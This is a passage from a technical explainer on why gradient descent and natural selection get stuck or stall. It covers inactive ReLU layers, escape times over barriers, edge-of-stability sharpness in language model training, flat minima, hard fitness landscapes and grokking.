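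However, extra neurons do not remove every bad minimum. Tian Ding, Dawei Li and Ruoyu Sun proved in 2019 that bad local minima can exist in networks of any width, for a large class of nonlinear activations (the functions that neurons apply to their weighted inputs). Constantin Christof and Julia Kowalczyk later showed that such minima are widespread for many activations, including ReLU.

One kind of bad local minimum is easy to construct at any width in a ReLU network where each neuron adds an adjustable constant, called its bias, to its weighted input. If the inputs are bounded and the biases in one layer are negative enough, every neuron in that layer outputs zero on all inputs, so the network gives the same answer for every input. If the network's final bias makes this answer the constant with the lowest loss, small changes to the parameters cannot lower the loss further because the layer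 still outputs zero, though a larger change might.

Both sides can therefore be right about wide networks, because bad minima exist but a typical run may have almost no chance of reaching one. That chance depends on the data as well as the width. Safran and Shamir cite earlier work showing that even a single neuron can have many bad minima on a specially chosen finite dataset, and that the probability of starting in one of their basins can approach 1 as the dimension grows.

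### Layers that never switch on

In *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) calculated how likely a training run is to start with a layer switched off. Their results cover ordinary SGD and many variants, including Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each parameter. The argument has five steps.

1. A ReLU has a slope of zero whenever its input is negative. A neuron is inactive if its input is negative for every example the network could receive.
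2. If all the neurons in one layer are inactive, the layer's output is the same for every example, and so is the network's.
3. To calculate the gradient for a parameter in or before that layer, the computer multiplies slopes along every path from the parameter to the output. Each path passes through the inactive layer, so each product contains a zero.
4. SGD therefore leaves those parameters unchanged. Adam does too, because it computes its steps from current and past gradients, which are all zero. After the step, the layer is still inactive, and the same reasoning applies to the next step and all later ones.
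5. Parameters after the layer can still change, but they only alter the constant answer. If the best prediction depends on the input, some network of the same shape has a lower true risk than any constant answer, and this run will never find it.

Random batches don't help the run escape, because the gradient for those parameters is zero on every example and so has no noise. The condition in the fifth step is necessary because a constant answer may be the best one. Do and colleagues cite a proof that, when a constant is best, SGD reaches the optimal true risk with probability one.

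A random start has a positive chance of producing an inactive layer in any such network, because only finitely many parameters need to fall in an unlucky range. So neither SGD nor Adam is certain to approach the optimal true risk, whatever the learning rate. The chance of failure may be tiny, though, and depends on the network's shape. Adding layers makes it more likely that at least one is inactive, while adding neurons to each layer makes it less likely that all the neurons in a layer are inactive.

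The proof relies on an easily counted case, in which all of a layer's weights and biases are negative. Such a layer is inactive if its inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative. If this layer and the one before it each have *l* neurons, the layer has l² weights and *l* biases. If each is equally likely to be positive or negative, they are all negative with probability 2^(−l(l+1)), or one in 4,096 for three neurons per layer. The true probability that the layer is inactive is higher, because this can happen in other ways too.

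The table compares this guaranteed minimum with the result of assuming that each neuron independently has a 10% chance of being inactive, which is not part of the theorem.

| Neurons per layer | Layers for a 50% chance of failure, at 10% per neuron | Layers that guarantee it by the all-negative count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 700 | about 2,800 |
| 5 | about 70,000 | about 740 million |
| 10 | about 7 billion | about 9 × 10^32 |

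For a fixed width, the chance of failure approaches one as layers are added. If the width grows too, the theorem applies only if the depth grows faster than an exponential function of the width squared. A network with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons is far from this regime. If each neuron has a 10% chance of being inactive, the chance that the network has a fully inactive layer is about 10^−998.

### Missing the optimum by a little

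Individual inactive neurons are much more common than inactive layers. If each neuron has a 10% chance of starting inactive, a layer of 1,000 would start with about 100 inactive neurons, and the chance of it having none is about 10^−46. An inactive neuron in the first hidden layer also receives no gradient, so it remains unused throughout training.

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) used this to prove a stronger result about the training loss of ReLU networks. The probability that SGD or Adam misses the exact global minimum approaches one at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer becomes wider or the network deeper. This holds even though the chance that a whole layer is inactive falls rapidly with width.

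This doesn't contradict the convergence proofs for wide networks, because the assumptions differ. Do and colleagues assume that the network cannot reach zero training loss. The training inputs in their theorem are all different, and a big enough network can fit any finite number of different inputs exactly, so the dataset must in effect grow with the network. Unused neurons could have reduced the error that remains. The convergence proofs assume that the network can fit every example, in which case it can do so without using every neuron. Do and colleagues emphasise that the loss SGD reaches may still be close to the lowest possible.

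An optimizer can miss the optimum for reasons other than a local minimum. Adam can settle at a suboptimal point even on a convex loss, which has no bad local minima, if the random gradients violate certain conditions. Some losses have no minimum. For example, the usual loss for classification can keep falling towards zero as the weights grow without limit.

### Practical networks and language models

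The theorem about inactive layers covers fully connected networks whose activation has a flat section. ReLU has one, but many common alternatives don't. Leaky ReLU, for instance, has a small positive slope for negative inputs. The smooth activations in most language models have no flat section either, although their slope can come very close to zero.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, remove another part of the argument. The signal can then bypass an inactive layer, so the network's output can still depend on its input and the gradient can still reach earlier layers. The inactive layer may stay inactive, but the network would lose some capacity instead of becoming constant. Total failure would also be easy to notice, because the network would give the same output for every input, and a programmer could start again with different random parameters.

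In practical networks, the inactive-layer theorem therefore mainly limits what anyone can prove about training. Safran and Shamir's minima are a more realistic concern because they trapped most runs from ordinary random starts, and a trapped network still performs well enough to look successful. But adding a few neurons removed those traps in every network size Safran and Shamir tested, and practical networks often have far more neurons than they need to fit their training data.

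Neither result applies directly to large language models. These networks predict the next piece of a text, and since text is never fully predictable, the lowest possible true risk is above zero. Developers also often use most of their training text only once. Each batch is then new to the network, so the average loss on that batch estimates the true risk. Proofs that a network can fit a fixed set of examples exactly do not cover this case.

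It is also hard to tell whether a language model has reached a bad minimum. Safran and Shamir knew the best possible loss was zero because they had built the target themselves. Nobody knows the lowest loss a given language model could reach, and confirming a local minimum would mean checking the curvature in billions of directions.

Too little training data can also leave a model with a high final loss, even without a local minimum. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using about as much computation as it had used for Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text and reached a lower loss. Gopher could almost certainly have represented a solution at least as good. Its training therefore ended well short of its best possible loss, and too little data is enough to explain why.

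## How depth, steepness and noise decide where gradient descent settles

A bad local minimum only matters if a training run stays in it. Some of SGD's noisy steps go uphill, and a long enough series of them can carry the run out. How long this takes depends mainly on how high the run must climb and how strong the noise is. Steepness can also help a run escape, because a gradient step that is too long for a sharp minimum overshoots and leaves it.

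### Waiting for enough uphill steps

Physicists worked out the wait for a particle that slides downhill through a thick liquid while random kicks knock it about. Suppose the particle is in a minimum of height V(x), and the lowest way out is over a pass of height V(z). If ε is the strength of the noise, then

average wait ≈ C × e^((V(z) − V(x)) / ε)

With ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 22,000 for a barrier of 1 and 485 million for a barrier of 2.

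*Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews several derivations, one of which shows where the exponential comes from. In any fixed interval of time, the particle has roughly the same small chance of crossing the pass, about e^(−barrier/ε), and the average number of intervals it needs is one divided by that chance. Earlier failures don't change the chance, so waiting times vary widely. About 37% of particles take longer than the average time, and about 1% leave within a hundredth of it.

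Curvature affects only the factor C. In one dimension,

C = 2π / √(curvature at the minimum × curvature at the pass)

where the curvature at the pass counts as positive. If two minima have equal barriers and similar passes, but one has 100 times the curvature, the particle leaves the sharper one ten times sooner. At ε = 0.1, lowering the barrier by just 0.23 would have the same effect. In this model, sharpness therefore makes a minimum slightly easier to leave, and depth matters far more.

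### Cooling slowly enough

If the temperature in simulated annealing falls too fast, the search may settle in a local optimum before it has had time to escape. Bruce Hajek determined the limit in 1988, in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*. For a temperature at step t of

T(t) = c / log(1 + t)

the probability that the search is at a global optimum approaches one if and only if c is at least as large as the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not global. The depth here is the smallest rise that takes the search from that minimum to somewhere lower. *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (2021) uses a similar quantity for continuous spaces, the critical depth, and describes it as the largest hill between a local minimum and the global one.

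The constant c matters because it sets how quickly the chance of escaping a trap falls. As a rough calculation, if each step is one attempt to leave a trap of depth d, with success probability e^(−d/T), the logarithmic schedule makes that probability (1 + t)^(−d/c) at step t. If c = d, the chance at step t is 1/(1 + t), and a trapped run has about a 90% chance of escaping by the time its step count has grown tenfold. If it is still trapped, it has the same chance over each further tenfold increase. If c is half of d, the chance at step t falls to 1/(1 + t)², and a run still trapped after 1,000 steps has about a 0.1% chance of ever escaping.

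The guarantee requires very long runs. With c = 1, the temperature takes 485 million steps to fall to 0.05 and about 2 × 10^17 steps to fall to 0.025. *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (2026) likewise finds that in continuous spaces the running time grows exponentially with the schedule's constant, which must exceed the depth of the deepest trap. Olivier Catoni showed that, for a fixed amount of computation, lowering the temperature exponentially works better than lowering it logarithmically.

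### The costliest trap on the way

In SGD the learning rate plays the role of temperature, because it scales the random part of each step along with the useful part. Azizian and colleagues calculated how long SGD takes to reach the global minimum at a constant learning rate. Their main example is a function of two variables with three minima in a row, separated by two saddle points:

global minimum – high pass – starting minimum – low pass – trap

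They turn this landscape into a graph. Each minimum or saddle is a node, and two nodes are connected if a path of steepest descent runs from one to the other. Moving downhill along a connection costs nothing. Moving uphill costs

2 × (rise in loss) / σ²

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise, which here is the same everywhere.

According to the function's formula, the high pass is about 1.6 above the starting minimum and the low pass only 0.8 above it. A run that leaves the starting minimum is therefore more likely to fall into the trap than to reach the global minimum. The trap lies 3.3 below the start, so a run that falls into it must climb a total of 4.9 to get over the high pass. This climb determines the average time:

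average number of steps ≈ exp(2 × 4.9 / (η σ²))

where η is the learning rate. The researchers used σ = 50. At a learning rate of 0.0005, for example, the exponential factor is about 2,500, whereas the direct route alone would give 13.

The easiest route to the global minimum is thus a poor guide to the average time, which depends on the trap that adds the most to it. Few runs may enter that trap. If the pass to the trap were higher than the pass to the global minimum, fewer runs would enter the trap, but those that did would take longer to climb out. These effects cancel, leaving the exponent of the average time unchanged. A typical run would then finish much sooner than the average.

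Azizian and colleagues tested the formula with 500 runs at each of several learning rates. The logarithm of the average time rose linearly with 1/η. The best-fitting line had an R² of 0.99, and a line with the slope predicted by the theory had an R² of 0.97. At each learning rate, the times formed two clusters, which roughly matched the runs that went directly to the global minimum and those that fell into the trap first.

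For landscapes in general, they proved upper and lower bounds that both have the form

average number of steps ≈ exp(E / η)

where E depends on the heights of the minima and passes, the noise and the starting point. If E = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a factor of about 22,000, and 0.05 gives about 485 million. Halving the learning rate squares the factor. Larger batches have a similar effect because they reduce the noise. With a batch four times as large, the noise variance is a quarter of what it was, so E rises from 1 to 4, and the factor at a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 2 × 10^17.

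E is zero for every starting point exactly when all local minima are global, and the time then no longer grows exponentially. For a network that does have bad local minima, meaning ones that aren't global, a proof that they are no deeper than some bound would also limit how long SGD takes to get past them.

The theorem applies only when the learning rate is small, and it ignores factors that grow more slowly than the exponential. It also assumes noise in every direction at every point, which excludes a network with an inactive layer, where the gradient and its noise are both zero. Calculating E would require knowing the heights of all the relevant passes, which nobody can map in a large network.

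Developers also lower the learning rate during training, far faster than Hajek's theorem would allow a temperature to fall. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, describe the schedule of OLMo-2, an openly released language model. Its learning rate rose for 2,000 steps, then fell along a curve planned to reach a tenth of the peak. A logarithmic schedule that began falling at step 2,000 would take about 10^33 steps to fall that far.

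### When a sharp minimum cannot hold the run

The theory of escape by noise assumes that each step is short compared with the minimum's width. Near a smooth minimum with curvature h, the gradient at distance x is hx, so one full gradient step gives

new distance = (1 − ηh) × old distance

If ηh exceeds 2, the step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. Gradient descent is therefore stable only up to a curvature of 2/η, which is 40 for a learning rate of 0.05. At h = 30, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.5, so the run crosses the minimum but halves its distance from it. At h = 50, the factor is −1.5, and the distance grows by half with each step.

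The table applies both calculations to the three minima used earlier to distinguish steepness from depth. The fourth column gives the exponential factor in the waiting time of a noisy search that takes very short steps, at a noise strength of 0.05. The last column gives the effect of one full gradient step at a learning rate of 0.05.

| Curvature | Distance to the rim | Barrier | Factor in the wait | Distance multiplied by |
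|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 22,000 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 22,000 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.1 | −4 |

The first two minima are equally deep, and random kicks alone would take a long time to get a search out of either. But at this learning rate, gradient descent without noise leaves the first minimum and never leaves the second. Starting 0.001 from the first minimum, it passes the rim in four steps.

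The smallest linear network, whose loss is (1 − ab)², shows where such a run may go. The largest curvature at each of its global minima, where ab = 1, is 2(a² + b²). At a = 5 and b = 0.2, that is about 50. Suppose a run starts at a = 5 and b = 0.201 with a learning rate of 0.05. Its loss starts at 0.000025, but the error grows by about half at every step, and the loss is above 16 by the 18th step. By then the swings have changed a as well as b. By the 24th step the run has settled near a = 3.6 and b = 0.28, where the curvature is about 26 and the minimum is stable.

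Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues described this behaviour in neural networks in 2020 and called it the catapult mechanism. The loss rises as the run leaves a region that is too sharp, and training later converges in a flatter one.

Kalra and colleagues calculate that for Adam with the common momentum setting of 0.9, the curvature limit is 19 times as high as 2/η, if curvature is measured relative to the step size that Adam gives each parameter. Even when curvature exceeds the limit, the loss may not rise on the next step, because the gradient may point mainly along flatter directions.

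### Training at the edge of stability

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that training usually runs close to the limit. They trained networks by gradient descent on the full dataset and tracked the largest curvature of the loss, which researchers call its sharpness. Sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η and then hovered there. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how the loss then oscillates from step to step but continues to fall over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

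Alex Damian and colleagues proposed an explanation for why training does not diverge when sharpness exceeds the limit. The run bounces across the valley in ever larger swings, which push it towards places where the valley is wider. Sharpness then falls below the limit, the swings die down, and sharpness can rise again. *The Road Taken* (2026) accordingly describes 2/η as a value that attracts the curvature rather than a strict threshold, although it finds systematic deviations from that value across optimizers. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises to the limit only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the learning rate allows it to increase.

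In SGD, each random batch has its own loss surface. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains that the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches, settles at 2/η. The sharpness of the full loss stays below that value.

Language models are too large for the usual methods of calculating sharpness, so evidence about them is recent. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, cancelled out its downward curvature, and simulated training on it at different learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation became unstable at learning rates close to the one used in training. In one run, it remained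 stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times that rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

The edge of stability was common but not universal. It disappeared when batches were small, and often when the learning rate fell, sometimes for the rest of the run. Very high learning rates took training well past the edge, and the final loss was worse. The loss also consistently curved downward in some directions, although after the first phase of training this curvature was at most a tenth as strong as the largest upward curvature. A local minimum has no such directions, so these models were not at local minima during training.

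Kalra and colleagues measured sharpness in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 with a method that needs less computation. They moved the model along its next update and found how far it could go before the loss increased, which took only five or six evaluations of the loss. A shorter distance means a sharper landscape. Sharpness fell quickly at the start of training, then rose for the rest of it while the learning rate declined. This rise is expected from the stability limit, because a smaller learning rate lets the model stay in sharper regions.

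### Whether SGD prefers flat minima

Many researchers believe that SGD tends to find flat minima and that this helps networks perform well on new data. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) traces the idea to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argued in 1997 that flat regions correspond to simpler models. A flat minimum tolerates imprecise parameters, so describing the parameters takes less information. In 2017 Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that training with small batches led to flatter minima than training with large ones.

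The same year, Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out that sharpness depends on how the parameters are written. In the two-parameter network, a = b = 1 and a = 5, b = 0.2 both multiply the input by 1, so they make identical predictions on all data, but the curvature is 4 at the first point and 50 at the second. ReLU networks can be rescaled in a similar way, because multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by it leaves the output unchanged. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a network generalises.

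This objection does not affect the stability limit. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 can stay at the first point but not at the second, even though the two networks are equivalent. Rescaling changes which solutions gradient descent can settle at without changing how good they are.

Researchers have tried to measure sharpness in ways that rescaling does not affect. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures distance by how much the network's predictions change rather than its parameters. But even with a better measure, flatter minima may not generalise better as a rule. In the synthetic tasks of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), both sharp and flat models generalised perfectly, and the paper links sharpness to the complexity of the function the network has learned.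 Kalra and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed, because flatter solutions perform better in some settings and worse in others.

It is also doubtful that SGD's noise always favours flatness. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, studied linear networks of any depth that learn from noisy labels. These networks have infinitely many global minima, some of them arbitrarily sharp. Earlier work had shown that SGD with a small learning rate behaves approximately as if it were minimising

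loss + (η/4) × average squared size of the batch gradient

Among equally good minima, SGD drifts towards those where the gradient varies least between batches. These are the flattest minima when the labels are equally noisy in every output, but they can be much sharper when some outputs are much noisier than others. In one test, sharpness stopped rising when training switched from SGD to gradients computed on all the data, so the batch noise had caused the rise. Nonlinear networks, including transformers (the type behind most language models), also ended in sharper places as the noise became more uneven.

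These results are compatible with the edge of stability. The calculation by Xu and colleagues assumes a learning rate close to zero, where the stability limit is so high that it excludes almost no minima. At a fixed learning rate, SGD cannot stay in a minimum whose curvature is well above the limit, whatever bias the noise introduces. The stability limit is therefore the better-supported reason to expect a large learning rate to keep SGD out of sharp minima, while a general bias toward flat minima is much less certain.

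### How flatness affects later training

After a language model's first training stage, developers usually fine-tune it on new tasks, which can damage abilities it already has. They may also store its parameters with lower precision to save memory. Both changes move the parameters. The original loss rises less with distance where the curvature is low, so a model that settles in a flatter region should lose less of its original ability.

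Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the idea with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, this method moves the parameters a short way uphill, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. In models of 20 million to 150 million parameters, SAM gave a similar or worse loss in the first stage of training. After fine-tuning, however, the SAM models had lost less of their earlier performance than ordinarily trained ones. After two 60-million-parameter models were fine-tuned to predict computer code equally well, loss on the original task had risen by about 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the ordinary one.

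The team also applied SAM to a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, but only late in training. The model forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics and 40% less when its parameters were stored in 4 bits. In the smaller models, a higher peak learning rate also reduced forgetting, even when it made the original loss worse, and lowering the learning rate over a shorter final period helped too. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found a matching pattern in another model, SmolLM, where forgetting increased suddenly at the point in training where the learning rate fell and sharpness grew.

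The model with the lowest loss at the end of the first stage is therefore not always the best starting point for the next. Whether the next stage should stay close to the original solution can also depend on the skill being measured. Kalra and colleagues found this when they further trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Its scores on school mathematics improved most if training moved it out of the region of low original loss, but its scores on a test of general knowledge were best preserved if it stayed there.

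### Which kind of steepness blocks progress

SGD gets stuck in a minimum when the barrier around it is high relative to the noise and the learning rate η. High curvature makes a minimum easier to leave. Curvature above 2/η forces the run out, and curvature below that limit slightly shortens the wait for noise to carry it out. A minimum can hold SGD for a very long time if it is deep and also wide enough to be stable. Lowering the learning rate makes escape harder because it weakens the noise and makes sharper minima stable.

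For natural selection, steepness usually strengthens the trap. Selection doesn't overshoot as gradient descent can, because a harmful mutant leaves fewer offspring while its parent's other descendants keep reproducing. If the valley is one mutation wide, a steeper first step also makes it deeper, which slows crossing by drift and by tunnelling. In wider valleys, a steep first step still lets fewer mutants survive long enough to gain the next mutation.

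High mutation rates are an exception. Suppose one asexual type has fitness 1.10 but every mutation kills it, while another has fitness 1.00 and its mutations do no harm. If a share m of offspring carry a new mutation, the first type multiplies by 1.10 × (1 − m) each generation, which is less than 1.00 once m exceeds about 9%. The second type, on the lower, flatter peak, then takes over, which biologists call survival of the flattest. Some viruses mutate this often, but most bacteria mutate far too rarely for it to matter.

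## Why a search can stall with no local peak in the way

The language models that Cai and colleagues examined during training were not at local minima. A search can make so little progress that it looks trapped even when it has not reached a local optimum. The path ahead may have too many steps to finish, or the search may be on a plateau.

### An uphill path that takes too long

On an additive landscape of 120 two-state loci, an adaptive walk reaches the peak in at most 120 steps. Walks on other single-peaked landscapes can take far longer. Kaznatcheev (2020), in *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology*, separates easy landscapes from hard ones, a distinction he introduced in a 2019 paper. In an easy family of landscapes, natural selection always reaches a local peak in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of loci, such as its square. In a hard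 family, the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power, so even with a moderate number of loci, a population may take too long to reach any local peak in practice.

An example with four mutations and invented fitness values shows how his construction works. Genotypes in neighbouring columns of the table differ by one mutation, as do those in the first and last columns.

| | Neither A nor B | A | A and B | B |
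|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither C nor D | 100 | 102 | 104 | 98 |
| C | 101 | 103 | 105 | 99 |
| D | 99 | 101 | 103 | 97 |
| C and D | 114 | 108 | 110 | 112 |

CD is the only peak, and no two mutations show reciprocal sign epistasis. From the genotype with none of the mutations, a greedy walk takes six steps:

none (100) → A (102) → AB (104) → ABC (105) → ABCD (110) → BCD (112) → CD (114)

The walk gains A and B and later loses both. A two-step route, C and then D, is available from the start, but the walk takes A first because A raises fitness by 2 and C alone raises it by only 1.

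C and D together rearrange the effects of A and B, so that the old peak, AB, becomes the start of a new climb. Another pair, E and F, can do the same to the whole four-locus landscape, as long as the gain from E is smaller than every gain along the existing path. The walk then takes its six steps, gains E and F, and takes six more, for a total of 14. Each further pair doubles the number of steps and adds two, so a landscape with n pairs takes 2^(n+1) − 2 steps.

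With 120 loci, that is about 2.3 × 10^18 steps. Kaznatcheev points out that even if a new mutation swept through the population every second, the climb would take longer than the time since the Big Bang. It would take 73 billion years, about five times as long.

If a landscape has no reciprocal sign epistasis, an improving path always leads to the peak in only as many steps as there are loci to change. Selection can't distinguish this path from longer ones, because it acts only on the next step. Choosing among improvements at random doesn't always help either. Srivastava and colleagues cite work by Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó (2006) on single-peaked landscapes where the length of random adaptive walks also grows faster than any fixed power of the number of loci.

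### When finding any peak is hard

In some landscapes, even a lucky walk must take a long route. Computer scientists study these landscapes with a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search. A problem is in PLS if a computer can quickly score any candidate and quickly either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. The task is to find any local optimum, even a poor one. A PLS-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for any PLS-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in PLS.

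In Max-Cut, for example, the aim is to divide a set of points joined by weighted links into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest possible total weight. A division is a local optimum if no move of a single point to the other group improves it. Finding a local optimum is PLS-complete.

An NK landscape with K = 2 can encode Max-Cut. Each point has a locus whose state shows its group, and each link has a locus of its own. The link's locus contributes the link's weight if its two points are in different groups, plus 1 if the locus itself is in state 1. This contribution depends on the link's locus and two others, as K = 2 allows. At any local peak, every link's locus is in state 1 and no point can improve the division by changing groups. A fast method for finding local peaks on NK landscapes would therefore solve Max-Cut and every other problem in PLS. Kaznatcheev proves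 that finding a local peak is PLS-complete whenever K is at least 2.

Most researchers doubt that PLS-complete problems have fast algorithms, according to *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026), but nobody has proved that none exist. If these researchers are right, no process can reliably find a local peak on all such landscapes in a reasonable time, even with recombination, learning or large jumps. Regardless of whether they are right, some of these landscapes have starting points from which every improving path is exponentially long, so any search that starts there and accepts only single improving changes will take that long.

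PLS-completeness concerns the hardest possible choice of fitness contributions. A typical NK landscape, with random contributions, may be much easier.

### How simple a hard landscape can be

Researchers have recently studied how little interaction between loci is enough to make a landscape hard. The interactions can be represented as a network in which a line joins every two loci that interact. Kaznatcheev and two co-authors proved that if this network is a tree, meaning it has no closed loops, no adaptive walk on L two-state loci takes more than L(L + 1)/2 steps, which is 7,260 steps for 120 loci.

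Slightly more complex networks have no such limit. Kaznatcheev and Volgering built a family of landscapes on which every improving path from one starting point is exponentially long. Yet the networks are so narrow that an algorithm can work through them from end to end, tracking only four loci at a time, and find the global optimum quickly, so the difficulty comes from moving one improving step at a time.

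*Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026) describes a windmill-shaped network in which many triangles share one central locus. With 121 loci, one improving path has about 10.7 billion steps, but from any starting point some improving path reaches a peak in at most 362 steps. How long a population takes to reach a peak on such a landscape depends almost entirely on which improvements it happens to make.

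It is unknown whether natural landscapes are like this. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from these constructions, which greatly simplify evolution. Kaznatcheev also treats the question as empirical, though he suggests that hard landscapes could explain the continuing fitness gains in Richard Lenski's long-running bacterial populations.

The 120-locus example is also unrealistic because the fitness gain per step would be tiny. Even if fitness rose a thousandfold over the whole climb, the average gain per step would be about 3 × 10^−18. Selection reliably favours a mutation only if its gain is larger than roughly one divided by the population size, so the population would need more than 10^17 individuals. In a smaller population, most of the steps would be effectively neutral. It is much more plausible that a population has climbed only part of a path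 thousands of steps long.

### Wandering on a plateau

On a plateau, a population has to find an exit by chance. Suppose 20 two-state loci have no effect on fitness until they are all in one particular combination. A random walk takes about 1.1 million steps on average to find it. Neutral mutations spread through a population at the same rate as they arise in one individual, whatever the population's size. If that rate is one per thousand generations, the search takes about a billion generations. (A large population can be faster, because its members spread out over the plateau and search different parts of it.)

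A slope around the target may not help much if the slope is hard to find. A random DNA sequence matches a given target at about a quarter of its letters. If fitness begins to rise only once half the letters match, about one in 15 million random 100-letter sequences is on the slope, and about one in 37 trillion random 200-letter sequences. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues show in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014) that adaptation can take time that grows exponentially with sequence length even where the slopes are broad.

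Many adaptive walks stall on plateaus in biomorphs, a computer model of evolving shapes that Richard Dawkins introduced in *The Blind Watchmaker*. Nine whole-number genes control how a branching figure grows, and a mutation raises or lowers one gene by one. In simulations by Srivastava and colleagues, 68% of walks ended on a local peak, and the other 32% were still going after a million steps. That limit is arbitrary, so some of the 32% might have left their plateau later. Plateaus are generally easier to leave than local peaks because the search never has to accept a loss.

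### Why a common form can beat a fitter one

Where a population leaves a plateau depends on which improvements mutation produces, as well as how good they are. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, examined all 46 million biomorph genotypes within a fixed range of gene values. These genotypes produce about 10 million shapes. About 9 million of the shapes come from only two genotypes each, while some of the others come from about 100,000 each.

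The common shapes tend to be simple. One gene sets the number of growth stages, and if growth stops early, some of the other genes are never used. Each unused gene can take any of its seven values without changing the shape, which multiplies the number of genotypes that produce that shape by seven.

Martin and colleagues simulated 2,000 biomorphs with no differences in fitness. One common shape appeared in about seven individuals per generation, a less common shape appeared once every 28 generations on average, and a rare one appeared twice in 100,000 generations.

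Such differences can outweigh selection. By Kimura's formula, a slightly helpful mutation's chance of spreading through a large population is roughly proportional to its advantage. The rate at which a new form takes over is therefore proportional to

rate at which mutation produces it × its fitness advantage

If mutation produces one form 200 times as often as another, and the rarer form has ten times the advantage, the common form will take over first about 95% of the time. Martin and colleagues also simulated a choice between two improvements, and for a range of fitness values the more common one won although it was less fit. No single mutation could turn it into the fitter form, and every shape other than these two and the original was lethal, so the population had moved from a plateau to a local peak.

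Natural RNA molecules fit the same pattern. Martin and colleagues cite a comparison of 68 natural shapes, in molecules 126 letters long, with the roughly 10^12 shapes possible at the same level of detail. All 68 are among the 96 most common. *The Ascent of the Abundant* points out that natural selection cannot favour a better trait that never arises. The comparison does not show that evolution missed something much better, though, because common shapes may also work well.

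### Slow starts and sudden drops in training

Neural networks can spend a long time in training near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero. A linear network with two weights, a and b, and loss (1 − ab)² has a saddle at a = b = 0. If both weights start at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.05, each step at first increases them by only about 10%. The loss is still 0.98 after 48 steps, but it is below 0.05 by step 80.

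A third layer makes the wait much longer. With loss (1 − abc)² and the same starting values, the run stays near the saddle for about 10,000 steps. Starting ten times closer to zero adds about 24 steps with two layers, but makes the wait ten times as long with three.

Larger networks can pass several saddles in turn. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes how a network with small initial weights stays near the saddle at the origin until it escapes, and then the loss drops suddenly. If the network is still too simple to fit the data, it approaches another saddle at a lower loss. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that theorists have proved this behaviour for linear networks and for some two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data. It remains unproved for the whole training of deeper networks.

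The pattern may not carry over directly to large models. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), it applies most directly to early training and simple settings, while noise and the collective behaviour of many neurons complicate it in larger models. The connection between the pattern and how parts of a transformer specialise is also not fully established, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

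### Generalisation that comes late

Sometimes the training loss falls quickly but performance on new examples stalls. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of all the possible equations in division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network answered these almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but showed very little ability to solve the other half until about step 100,000. It needed nearly a million steps to solve those almost perfectly too. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

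Judging by training accuracy alone, the network appeared to have finished learning at step 1,000. Over the next 99,000 steps, it could still move between solutions that fit the training data almost equally well, although its accuracy on new equations might have made it look stuck.

The change inside a network can be much more gradual than the jump in its accuracy. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed this in 2023 for a small transformer that learned modular addition. The parts that compute the general solution developed steadily before accuracy on new examples rose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also says that a sudden jump in performance does not mean any single component changed suddenly.

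Researchers disagree on how to explain grokking. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* describes an account of grokking as a phase transition involving many neurons at once, rather than a passage from one saddle to the next.

### A gradient that carries almost no signal

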